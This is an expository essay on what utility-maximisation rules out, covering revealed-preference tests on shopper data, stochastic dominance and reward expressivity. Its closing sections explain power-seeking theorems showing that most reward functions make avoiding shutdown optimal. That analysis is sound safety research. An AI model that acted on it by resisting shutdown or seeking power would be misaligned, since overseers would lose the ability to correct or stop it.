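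We can also derive this from the condition for a single menu. Suppose the agent writes down a plan with one action for each of n menus, and a fair draw then decides which menu it faces. The expected utility of the plan is the average of the expected utilities of its actions, so

spread of the plans = (1/n) × [spread(u, M₁) + … + spread(u, Mₙ)].

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if the member is flat on every menu. A plan is best for a member exactly when each action in the plan is best on the menu it was chosen from. Testing a pattern of choices is therefore the same as testing one action on a menu of plans, if the agent's utility function is stable and its choice on one menu doesn't affect the value of the options on another.

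The shopping trips show why the weaker condition matters. The class contains every strictly increasing utility function, and each budget line is a menu because these shoppers spend all their money. The function 2a + b gives every basket on Monday's line a utility of 10, and a + 2b is constant along Tuesday's line. The class therefore rules out no basket on either line when that line is considered alone.

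But no function in the class is flat on both lines. The lines cross, so a function that was flat on both would give every basket on them the same utility. Yet (6, 2) on Tuesday's line contains more of both fruits than (5, 0) on Monday's, so it must have a higher utility. The two menus together therefore meet the condition, and the class rules out buying (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday.

The last two rows of the table fail the condition. If the prices are £2 and £1 on both trips, 2a + b is constant along each budget line, whatever the incomes. If the second budget is £25 and the prices are reversed, some strictly increasing function has both budget lines among its indifference curves, so it is also constant along each.

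For two budget lines of this kind, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, but it isn't always sufficient. Dean (2015) points out in *Testing for Rationality* that choices from two menus with no options in common satisfy the usual tests whatever the agent chooses. Suppose one menu offers an apple and a banana, the other offers a cherry and a plum, and a class contains every function that gives the four fruits different numbers. Every function in the class has positive spread on both menus, but the class permits all four combinations of choices.

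Adding two more menus, one with the banana and the cherry and one with the plum and the apple, would connect the choices. The class would then rule out cycles, as it does with three fruits.

Gaps in the data can break such connections. Hal Varian showed in 1988 that if a record lacks all the prices or all the quantities of a single good, an observer can always fill them in so that the record satisfies GARP, as Crawford and De Rock report. The missing series has the same effect as the time of the choice in the Allais paradox, because the observer can adjust it separately for every purchase.

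### Comparing shoppers with chance

When shoppers satisfy GARP, it's hard to know how much this supports economic theory. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) say it could be either a triumph for the theory or a warning that its conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes".

We can use the random shopper to tell them apart. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars used them to measure the power of GARP tests. Bronars's measure is the probability that a random shopper facing the same budgets as the real one would violate GARP. For the Monday and Tuesday budgets, it is 1/9.

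Beatty and Crawford combine this kind of information with the results of the test, using a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991:

predictive success = pass rate − area.

The pass rate is the share of real shoppers whose purchases satisfy GARP. The area is the share of all possible behaviour that satisfies it, which researchers usually calculate as one minus Bronars's power. A score near 1 means almost all real shoppers satisfy GARP and almost no random shoppers would. A score near 0 means real shoppers satisfy it about as often as random ones, and a score near −1 means almost all real shoppers violate it even though random shoppers would nearly always satisfy it.

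On the Monday and Tuesday budgets the area is 8/9, so even if every shopper satisfies GARP, the score is only 1/9. If prices never change, no choices can violate GARP, so the pass rate and the area are both 1 and the score is always 0.

In their 2010 working paper, Beatty and Crawford describe their data as a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers, covering a broad range of goods. They conclude that taking the area into account can lead economists to "radically" reassess how well their theory performs.

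Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, gives detailed figures for Spanish households and adds confidence intervals to Selten's measure. The sample contains 671 households from a survey that ran from 1985 to 1997, each observed for eight quarters, with spending divided into 14 categories of nondurable goods. It includes only households that bought tobacco in every quarter, because three of the four models compared concern planning over time and two of those three also concern habits. For each household, Demuynck simulated 1,000 random records on the same budgets.

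The first model is the one that GARP tests, in which a household maximises the same utility function every quarter. In the life-cycle model, the household also plans its spending over time, adding up the utilities of all the quarters with later ones counting for less. The habits model lets last quarter's tobacco affect this quarter's utility, and the addiction-stock model lets the effects of smoking build up and wear off gradually. Demuynck combines the pass rate and the area in three different ways, from which we can work out approximate values for both:

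| Model | Pass rate | Area | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same utility function every quarter (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Habits | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| Addiction stock | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

GARP clearly has the highest pass rate, but random shoppers would have passed almost as often as these households did. The 95% confidence interval for its predictive success is −0.008 to 0.033. The data therefore give little reason to think that the households were closer to maximising a stable utility function than random shoppers would have been. They also don't show that the households chose at random, since most shoppers of any kind would pass this test.

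The life-cycle model has the opposite problem of ruling out nearly everything, including what 670 of the 671 households did. Only the addiction-stock model has a confidence interval wholly above zero.

Selten gave an axiomatic argument for subtracting the area from the pass rate. If we divide the pass rate by the area instead, the life-cycle model comes first with a score of 6.7. But this score rests on a single household, and its confidence interval runs from −6.5 to 19.8.

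Dean tells students that people in real data almost always violate GARP, while about 92% of Demuynck's households satisfied it. Differences in the budgets help reconcile the two statements. A laboratory experiment can offer many budgets that cross each other, so one careless choice is enough to violate GARP, whereas eight quarters of household spending may contain few opportunities to violate it.

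### Is a random shopper the right comparison?

Crawford and De Rock point out that there are many alternatives to rational choice and no obvious benchmark among them. The test's power depends heavily on which alternative we pick. A snob who spends everything on whichever fruit costs more buys (5, 0) on Monday and (0, 5) on Tuesday, though each basket would have cost only £5 on the other trip. A random shopper facing these two budgets fails the test one time in nine, while the snob fails it every time.

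James Andreoni and colleagues suggest replacing uniform random choices with draws from the choices people actually made, which gives a more realistic alternative. They also propose a measure that needs no alternative model. For a shopper who satisfies GARP, it is the smallest change in the budgets that would make the same purchases violate GARP. If that change is small, the test was sensitive to departures from GARP.

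Boccardi (2015), in *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models*, objects that Selten's measure doesn't account for how a shopper's own choices affect the chance of detecting a mistake. Two shoppers who face the same budgets have the same area, even if one bought (4, 2) on Monday and can violate GARP on Tuesday while the other bought (2, 6) and can't. Boccardi's alternative scores a model by how precisely it predicts a shopper's choice on a new budget, allowing for some error in the choices already observed. The predictions become narrower with more observations and wider when the model fits poorly.

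### How power grows with data

More shopping trips make a test harder to pass. If a random shopper faces Monday's budget n times and Tuesday's n times, choosing afresh on each trip, the record violates GARP once there is at least one purchase in each of the two critical thirds. The probability is

(1 − (2/3)ⁿ)²,

which is 11% for one trip of each kind, 31% for two and 97% for ten.

A shopper who always buys (2, 6) on Mondays and (6, 2) on Tuesdays may behave inconsistently at other prices, but an observer who only repeats the same budgets will never find out.

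Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, therefore consider an observer who sees what a shopper buys on budgets drawn at random. They assume that a small change in prices or income changes the shopper's basket by at most L times as much. Without such an assumption, the shopper could behave rationally on every budget in the sample and in any way on the budgets between them.

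The distance between two ways of shopping is here the average distance between the baskets they lead to, over the same distribution of budgets. Suppose the shopper is further than ε from every rational way of shopping. With enough observations, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every smooth rule that fits the record is within ε of the shopper's true rule. No rational rule is that close, so in that case none fits the record, and the record fails GARP. A shopper who maximises utility never fails the test, however large the sample.

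The number of observations that guarantees this is at most of the order of

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)],

where ℓ is the number of goods. Greater confidence is cheap, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Finer detection is expensive. With four goods, the largest term grows with the seventh power of 1/ε, so halving the departure that the test must detect multiplies the guaranteed sample size by about 128, even if we ignore the logarithm.

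This guarantee covers the worst case, and the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues needed far fewer observations. They distorted each of 500 standard demand functions for four goods so that no utility function could produce it, then looked for the smallest sample in which the test rejected at least 90% of the distorted functions. For GARP, halving the size of the distortion raised the required number of observations by only about 37%.

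They ran the same exercise for narrower classes of utility functions, including *homothetic* functions, which rank two baskets the same way after both are scaled by the same factor. Another class was expected utility functions with two equally likely states of the world. Small distortions required large samples in the GARP test but only modest ones in the tests for these two classes. The same number of budgets can therefore be enough to test one class and far too few to test another.

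Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, because an economist seldom knows L or the distribution of prices. Prices in their simulations varied more than they usually do in real data, which made departures from the theory easier to detect.

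## Which classes of utility functions rule out behaviour?

A narrower class of utility functions rules out at least as much behaviour, but it is more likely to exclude the agent's actual function, in which case its predictions can be wrong. A modeller therefore wants a class that rules out a lot of behaviour with few assumptions.

### Any function of money

Suppose an agent takes £3 instead of a coin toss between £10 and £11, and later takes £4 instead of a sure £1,000. A utility function that gives 1 to £3 and £4 and 0 to every other amount makes both choices best. A function built the same way fits any series of choices in which each lottery is offered only once and no two lotteries share an amount, so the class of all functions of money rules out none of these series. The Allais contradiction depends on the same amounts appearing in more than one choice.

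Requiring the utility function to be a polynomial doesn't help rule out behaviour if its degree can be as high as we like. For any n different amounts of money, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less takes whatever values we choose at those amounts. For example, (x − 10)(x − 11)/56 is 1 at £3 and 0 at £10 and £11.

A limit on the degree does restrict behaviour. Under a quadratic function, a lottery's expected utility depends only on its mean payoff and its mean squared payoff. Take the three money lotteries from earlier (A pays £3 for certain, B gives an even chance of £10, and C a one-in-ten chance of £80) and add D, a one-in-four chance of £20. D has a mean of 5 and a mean square of 100, and so does a mixture of 14.2% A, 76.3% B and 9.5% C. Under any quadratic function, D's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the other three expected utilities, so D can be best only if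 all four tie. Only a constant function makes them tie, so the quadratics rule out choosing D once the modeller excludes constant functions.

Cubics permit it. Under 50x² − x³, D is worth 3,000, B 2,000 and A 423, while C is worth less than nothing.

### A few outcomes, or one lasting quantity

Hoagy considers several narrower classes. One sorts everything that could happen into a few outcomes, such as being alive in 20 years or not. With n outcomes, fixing the worst at 0 and the best at 1 leaves n − 2 utilities free. If the only outcomes are survival and death, and the agent prefers survival, no utilities are free, so the agent must take whichever action gives the best chance of survival. This class predicts a choice from almost every menu, but many of the predictions are wrong. For example, someone who drives to a concert accepts a small risk of death for an enjoyable evening, which the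 model leaves out. Hoagy doesn't object to the approach but wants a more expressive theory.

Another candidate is a linear function of some lasting quantity. In *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with $1.2 million to allocate. A liver transplant for a sick child costs $1 million, maintaining an MRI machine $500,000, an anaesthetic monitor $400,000 and surgical tools $200,000. Suppose these would save 1, 5, 8 and 2 lives respectively. Buying the transplant and the tools uses the whole budget and saves 3 lives, while buying everything except the transplant costs $1.1 million and saves 15.

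An administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved will buy those three, which is also what someone would do if they valued a life at any price between $100,000 and $1 million. No price fits buying the transplant and the tools but not the monitor, because that means paying $1 million for one life while refusing to save others at $50,000 each.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses the same example, with an administrator called Robert who has $100 million, but qualifies the conclusion. Robert doesn't care about money. The price per life only measures how many lives each dollar could have saved elsewhere, and Robert may never have thought of a figure. A single price can also fail to fit Robert's choices when the options are large and indivisible. With $4 million left, Robert can't buy 15 lives for $5 million and may have to settle for 8 lives at $4 million,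 even though each life costs more.

Hoagy finds it unsurprising that utility theory works here, since Robert's preferences were already linear in a persistent real-world variable. Most of the constraint on Robert's behaviour comes from the assumption that he counts lives equally, as we can see by relaxing it. Suppose children and old people may count differently, with any positive weights. Robert may then give up 8 old people to save 2 children, or give up 1 child to save 2 old people, but not both. The first trade implies that a child counts for at least 4 old people, and the second implies at most 2. Making the second trade twice and the first once would leave the same number of children alive but 4 fewer old people.

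The modeller could go on to give boys and girls different weights, and so on. If every patient has a separate weight, the class rules out only wasteful choices, where Robert could have saved one more person without losing anyone.

### Smooth preferences over resources

Hoagy first guessed that smoothness would constrain behaviour, for preferences over a finite number of resources that last and keep roughly the same value over time. Requiring roughly constant value stops time from acting as a free variable. But smoothness alone is a weak requirement, since polynomials are smooth. Whether a class constrains behaviour depends on how fast its utility functions can change.

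Consider the Allais choices again, with 1 million replaced by £1,000,001 in the second pair. Set the utility of nothing to 0 and of £5 million to 1, and suppose that one more pound never changes utility by more than k. The amount by which W beats X, plus the amount by which Z beats Y, is

0.11 × [u(£1,000,000) − u(£1,000,001)],

which is at most 0.11k. If k is one millionth, an agent can still make both choices, but only if it is almost indifferent each time. A limit on the slope therefore rules out the usual preferences for anyone who holds them by a clear margin.

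If utility also increases with money, the bracket is negative and the contradiction returns, even without a limit on the slope. The slope still matters if the second pair uses £999,999 instead. The assumption that more money is better is useful well beyond this case, and economists have worked out exactly what it implies.

### When everyone who wants more money agrees

The *cumulative distribution* of a lottery, F(x), is the probability of getting x or less. A lottery with distribution F *first-order stochastically dominates* one with distribution G if

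F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x.

In other words, whatever target we set, F gives at least as good a chance of exceeding it. The lecture notes in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* prove that this holds if and only if every weakly increasing utility function makes F at least as good as G. ("Weakly increasing" means that more money is never worse.)

To see why, list the possible amounts in order as x₀, x₁ and so on. A lottery's expected utility is

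u(x₀) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × P(at least xᵢ).

If F dominates G, the probability of getting more than any given amount is at least as high under F. An increasing utility function never gives these probabilities negative weights, so expected utility is also at least as high under F. If F does not dominate G, then F(x) > G(x) at some amount x. An agent whose utility is 1 for amounts above x and 0 otherwise then strictly prefers G.

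Compare a coin toss that pays £12 or nothing with one that pays £10 or nothing. Both have F = 1/2 for every amount below £10. From £10 up to £12 the first still has 1/2 while the second has 1, so the first dominates. Its advantage in expected utility is

½ × [u(12) − u(10)],

which is positive for every strictly increasing function. The class of strictly increasing functions therefore rules out the £10 toss when both are on the menu.

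The class of weakly increasing functions doesn't rule out this behaviour, because it includes the constant functions, which give the two tosses equal utility. Adding constant functions to a class never changes whether all its members rank one toss at least as high as the other, but a single tie means they don't all rank it strictly higher. Removing the constant functions isn't enough to fix this, because min(x, 10) isn't constant and also gives the two tosses equal utility. MIT's theorem describes the rankings that all weakly increasing functions share, but a modeller needs *strictly* increasing functions to turn those rankings into a prediction.

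Every agent that strictly prefers more money chooses F over G if F is never above G and is below it somewhere. Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) states a strict version, in which F must be below G throughout the range, except at the ends and perhaps at isolated points. That condition is stronger than necessary, because the two tosses have identical distributions below £10, yet every such agent chooses the £12 toss.

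On a larger menu, the class can rule out a lottery that no single alternative dominates. Suppose the agent can choose £4 for certain, a coin toss for £10 or nothing, or a third lottery that pays nothing with probability 1/4, £3 with probability 1/2 and £9 with probability 1/4. Neither of the first two dominates the third. But an equal mixture of them pays nothing with probability 1/4, £4 with probability 1/2 and £10 with probability 1/4, which is better than the third lottery for everyone who wants more money.

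### When everyone who is also cautious agrees

For money, concavity means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. An agent with a concave function is *risk-averse*, meaning it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's mean payoff for certain. To compare lotteries for these agents, we take the area under each lottery's cumulative distribution from the lowest possible amount up to an amount t. One lottery *second-order stochastically dominates* another if its area is no larger than the other's for every t.

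Here are the areas for three lotteries whose payoffs lie between £0 and £12:

| Area up to t | £5 for certain | £6 for certain | Coin toss for £12 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| t = 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| t = 12 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Capping all payoffs at t reduces the lottery's mean payoff to t minus the area. With a cap of £8, the certain £6 still has a mean of £6, while the toss has a mean of £4. Any increasing concave function of finitely many amounts is a constant plus a sum of capped payoffs, min(x, t), with positive weights. A lottery with a higher mean under every cap is therefore at least as good for all such functions. The condition is also necessary, because each capped payoff is itself an increasing concave function.

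The sure £6 dominates the toss. This also follows from the definition of concavity, since u(6) can't be less than the average of u(0) and u(12). But the class of strictly increasing concave functions doesn't rule out choosing the toss, because it includes u(x) = x, which gives both options equal expected utility. The class does rule it out if the modeller requires strict concavity or if the sure payment rises to £7.

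The sure £5 has a smaller area than the toss at t = 5 and a larger one at t = 12, so neither dominates. An agent with u(x) = x takes the toss, because its expected utility is 6 and the utility of the £5 is 5. An agent with u(x) = √x takes the £5, because its utility is 2.24 and the expected utility of the toss is 1.73.

Textbooks differ on whether the lotteries must have the same mean. Princeton University's definition requires it, so that risk-averse agents prefer one lottery and risk-loving agents the other. When the means are equal, the result covers every concave utility function, including those that decrease with money. When the means differ, it covers only the increasing ones. For example, the function −x is concave, but an agent with that utility function prefers the toss to a certain £7.

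MIT also describes the case with equal means in another way. One lottery dominates another if adding noise that averages zero at every payoff turns the first into the second. The £12 toss, for example, is £6 for certain plus a fair bet of £6.

A risk-averse agent can prefer the higher-variance of two lotteries with the same mean. In an example from Princeton University, one lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability and another pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 3, and their variances are 5 and 5.607. If utility rises by 2 for each unit up to 3 and by 1 for each unit after that, the function is concave, and the second lottery has the higher expected utility, 5.033 against 5. A modeller who knows only that the agent is risk-averse therefore can't predict which lottery it will choose. If the modeller assumes a strictly concave quadratic utility function, only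 the mean and variance matter, and the class rules out choosing the second lottery.

A modeller can also narrow the class by assuming a minimum degree of caution. Suppose every member has the form φ(√x), where φ is strictly increasing and concave. Since √5 is greater than the average of √0 and √12, every member prefers the sure £5, which settles the choice that second-order dominance left open. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) develops a series of orders, indexed by a number α ≥ 1, for narrower sets of risk-averse agents. Second-order dominance is the case α = 1, and the other orders can compare some lotteries that it can't.

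How much the modeller needs to assume therefore depends on the options available. To predict the choice between the £12 and £10 tosses, it is enough to assume that the agent wants more money, and a theory of its caution would only add an assumption that could be wrong. To predict a choice between £5 and the toss, the modeller has to specify how cautious the agent is.

### World states instead of histories

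Shah's construction rewards the agent for its own actions, given its history. Some participants in the debate replied that the intended utility functions depend only on states of the world, meaning snapshots at a particular time. The money pump argument then works again, because if more money is better, every function of the final fruit and the final balance rules out paying three pennies to end up with the same fruit. A function of whole histories can permit the payment, because the agent may value the cycle of trades itself.

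Excluding earlier history from the reward isn't enough to rule out behaviour if the reward can still depend on the current action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a modeller can choose any non-empty list of acceptable actions for each state and give a reward of 0 for actions on the list and −1 for others. The optimal policies are then exactly those that follow the lists. If each list has one action, any fixed rule from states to actions can be made uniquely optimal in this way.

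Such rewards can't express a connection between choices in different states. In the task "always go in the same direction", always going left and always going right are both acceptable. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some states and right in others. A reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that similar gaps exist whether we describe a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of trajectories.

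Whether these gaps arise depends on what counts as a state. If the state also records which way the agent first went, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample of this type, in which the agent must act differently in two states, and reports that a simple construction of a new state removes it.

For agents that choose partly at random, the difference between rewarding actions and rewarding states is easier to measure. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which has weight λ. Any policy π that gives every action some probability is then optimal for the reward

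f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s),

which is Shah's construction adapted to noisy behaviour. If reward may depend only on the state, the policy must satisfy a system of equations. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 20 equations in 10 unknowns, so most policies fail. For example, an agent must be equally likely to take any two actions that have the same effect on the next state.

The same restriction gives an exact maximiser more freedom. If twitches leave no trace in the world, every state-based utility function assigns the same utility to every option Shah's robot has. The robot is then a maximiser however it twitches, so the class permits any twitches.

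Snapshots can also contain too much detail. A complete snapshot includes every clock, so a utility function over complete snapshots can value a million pounds differently at noon and at 12:05. Shah doubts that snapshots rescue the argument unless they are very coarse and record only features that people care about. Another participant suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish them. No utility function could then favour one random sequence of twitches over another, because no such process is likely to distinguish them.

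Coarse snapshots leave out some sensible goals. For example, an author may want someone to read their book in each of the next thousand years, but a snapshot at the end may not show whether this happened.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proposes a more exact limit. An agent can care about things it never sees, as when someone in Dominica donates money to save a life in Africa. But there must be some experiment that would give evidence about whether the agent got what it wanted.

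An *instrumental state* gives the probability of every future observation for every way the agent might act. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each of these states. It must be continuous, and it must be affine, meaning that a probabilistic mix of two states gets the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a function on instrumental states meets these conditions exactly when there is an experiment, certain to end, and a bounded rule for scoring its results, such that the expected score from any starting state equals that state's reward.

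Kosoy illustrates the idea with a box whose levers shape scrap metal behind a shutter, and opening the shutter ruins whatever is inside. In a simpler version, the agent pulls one of two levers each evening. The left lever leaves a paperclip in the box with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.1. The box resets overnight, and nothing else distinguishes one day from another. The instrumental state in the evening then depends on one number q, the probability that opening the shutter would reveal a paperclip, so the reward must be

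R = a + bq.

The experiment for R = q is to open the shutter and score 1 for a paperclip. The agent doesn't have to carry out this experiment, and shouldn't if it wants paperclips. The function q² isn't allowed because it would give 0.25 to a box with q = 0.5 but an average of 0.5 to an even chance of a full or an empty box, and no experiment can distinguish the two.

If b is positive, the agent pulls the left lever every evening, and if b is negative, it always pulls the right one. Excluding b = 0 from the class therefore rules out alternating between the levers. The modeller has to exclude b = 0 separately, because a constant function is also continuous and affine.

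Kosoy also defines *semi-instrumental* reward functions, which may also depend on the history of actions and observations. Here b could be positive on odd evenings and negative on even ones, which permits alternating. Kosoy notes that for any policy and any prior beliefs, it's easy to construct a semi-instrumental function that makes the policy optimal. Kosoy says only that optimality "seems like a stronger condition" for the narrower class.

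The constraint is stronger in the box example because the days are alike. If the box also contained a calendar, opening the shutter would reveal both the date and the paperclip, and an instrumental function could assign positive utility to paperclips on odd dates and negative utility on even ones. The class also excludes the preferences of anyone who cares about having kept a promise even after every trace of it has gone.

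### Limits on description length

Another class allows utility functions about any subject but requires them to be short. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of at most 100 bits, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways for Shah's robot to twitch left or right a thousand times. If each function has only one best sequence, the class permits fewer than one sequence in 2⁸⁹⁹. A function that lists the robot's twitches needs about a thousand bits, so it is too long to qualify.

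The condition that each function has only one best sequence is essential. A limit on length alone would admit the constant function, which is among the shortest and rules out no behaviour because it rates every sequence equally.

*Consequentialists*, a forum post on what makes something an agent, applies this idea by giving simpler utility functions more weight. On this account, something is an agent to the extent that utility functions weighted this way predict its behaviour. A rock hardly counts, because the function it maximises is complicated and picks out outcomes in a very strange way.

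The usual objection is that length depends on the language. If a programming language has a one-letter command for the robot's whole record of twitches, the function that rewards those twitches becomes short. The post replies that other useful theories have the same weakness. For instance, Bayesian reasoning needs a reasonable prior, and people manage to choose one. A good method can make it obvious when someone has rigged the language, though it can't prevent them from doing so.

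That reply relies on judgement, but it has some mathematical support. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If that program takes 1,000 bits, switching languages can't make a million random twitches simple. The objection is therefore serious when the record is short or someone picks the language after seeing the behaviour, but much weaker when the record is long and the language is fixed in advance.

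A commenter on the post argued that simplicity still isn't enough. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, probably minimises some reasonably concise function whenever it runs, though that function might be as complex as the network itself. The function would be about the network's internal numbers, and would reveal little about what the characters in the model's text want. The post's author replied that if such an unfamiliar theory accurately predicted what people would do, and was practical to use, it would be worth switching to, but that until then we have to model people in terms of familiar things like money and prestige.

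## What can be predicted when most members of a class agree but not all?

A class of utility functions rules out an action only if every function in the class ranks some other action higher, so one unusual function can prevent a prediction. A modeller who is willing to guess can instead predict what an agent would do under most of the functions.

Suppose an agent can go left to outcome x, or right to a further choice between y and z. It goes left if it likes x best, and right if it likes y or z best. Four of the six strict rankings of the three outcomes put y or z first. The class of all six rankings rules out neither direction, but if the rankings are equally likely, the agent goes right with probability 2/3. More generally, right is the better guess whenever the chance that x comes first is below 1/2.

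One agent going left doesn't contradict this prediction, so the modeller would need to watch many agents from the class to test it. About 67 out of 100 should go right. If only 40 did, that would be strong evidence that the rankings weren't equally likely.

### Attainable utility

An agent's *attainable utility* after an action is the highest expected utility it can still reach. Attainable utility is u(x) after going left and the larger of u(y) and u(z) after going right. If the three utilities are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, attainable utility averages 1/2 after going left and 2/3 after going right.

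Hoagy's condition requires the choice of action to change attainable utility for every member of the class. The commenter who was probably Alex Turner also linked it to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as money or staying alive. Considering the ability to get utility, rather than utility itself, would let researchers study this idea formally. The commenter expected the link to hold for many distributions over reward functions, including the uniform one, but had not yet published the work.

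Going right is the better guess because more of the outcomes lie that way. The condition alone doesn't support this guess, since all six rankings satisfy it and going right is best under only some of them.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises this observation in theorems. Rohin Shah, who described the twitching robot, is a co-author. The agent in the paper moves among finitely many states, each with its own reward, and maximises its total discounted reward, with discount factor γ.

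In the running example, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It can't return once it has chosen. The right-hand room has two spots where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand room has one such spot and another that the agent must leave after each visit.

They measure the agent's power in a state s by its average attainable utility over many possible reward functions R:

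POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown, about 7/12 at the left-hand spot where the agent can stay, and 2/3 at either right-hand spot.

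These figures depend on the distribution. If the only possible reward function pays for being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also use a method that assumes no particular distribution. They take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action is optimal "for most" reward functions, compared with another, if every such list contains at least as many assignments that strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. ("Most" therefore allows a draw.)

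For the choice between left and right, the lists look like this:

| Utilities to assign to x, y and z | Favour left | Tie | Favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the utilities of x and y shows that at least as many assignments strictly favour right as left. If an assignment strictly favours left, x has the highest utility. After the swap, y has the highest utility, so the new assignment strictly favours right. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own counterpart that favours right. Assignments with z on top also favour right, and the swap never produces them, so they add to the number favouring right.

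The general theorem requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other, after some pairs of states are swapped. The agent must also have no other route to the states involved. If it could come back after taking the action with fewer options, it would give up nothing by taking it. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy, so they prove another theorem for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the states they keep returning to matter.

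In the two-room example, the agent can stay forever in any of four places, including shutdown. At most a quarter of the reassignments can give shutdown a strictly higher reward than the other three. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of them, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The original theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

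The theorem is about where agents end up, so a robot may still pass through a spot where most reward functions wouldn't have it stay. More POWER also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Suppose a short road leads to two prizes, and a slightly longer road leads to the same two and a third. If the prizes' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so the longer road gives more POWER. But the agent takes it only when the third prize is the best, about a third of the time. Turner and colleagues give an environment with the same figures.

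### Why the constant function stops mattering

The constant function, in the last row of the table, favours neither direction, so the count is 0 to 0 and the theorem still holds.

With a continuous distribution, the constant function also has probability zero. If u(x) and u(y) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each pair of values is a point in a square. The pairs with equal values form the diagonal, which has no area. More generally, two actions with different lotteries tie only if the utilities satisfy a particular linear equation, whose solutions have no volume. The constant function and all the other functions that tie are therefore still in the class, but they have no effect on the probabilities.

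Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a continuous distribution of this kind. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes weaker assumptions about the distribution, so it has to give constant functions probability zero explicitly. Tarsney's reason is that a system with a constant utility function has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent.

A modeller who is unsure whether a system has goals can include the possibility that it has none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is indifferent, in which case it chooses by tossing a coin. The probability that it goes right then falls from 2/3 to 0.65. Under the every-member test, including an indifferent agent in the class would leave no prediction.

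### When more power helps every agent

Tarsney defines power by the lotteries that an agent can bring about. In some cases, every agent with a non-constant utility function prefers more of it. Suppose an agent can accept an equal chance of three outcomes, or choose one outcome to have probability 1/2 while the others have 1/4 each. If it chooses its favourite, its expected utility is

3/4 × (average utility) + 1/4 × (highest utility).

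This is higher than the average utility unless all three outcomes have the same utility. An agent with any non-constant utility function would therefore reject the equal chance. Tarsney proves that the same is true whenever the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Such an agent would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

An extra option doesn't always make an agent more likely to choose the direction that offers it. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. If these preferences are equally likely, the agent is equally likely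 to go up or down, despite the extra option below.

Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the stronger result, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. He thinks the result is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may reveal little about agents in a world where many others also hold power.

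### Extra resources in an earlier model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. Extra resources let the agent take more actions, and they never lower its attainable utility because it can always leave them unused. To conclude that extra resources strictly raise attainable utility, Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's best strategy includes an action it can't take without them. Their argument doesn't involve counting utility functions.

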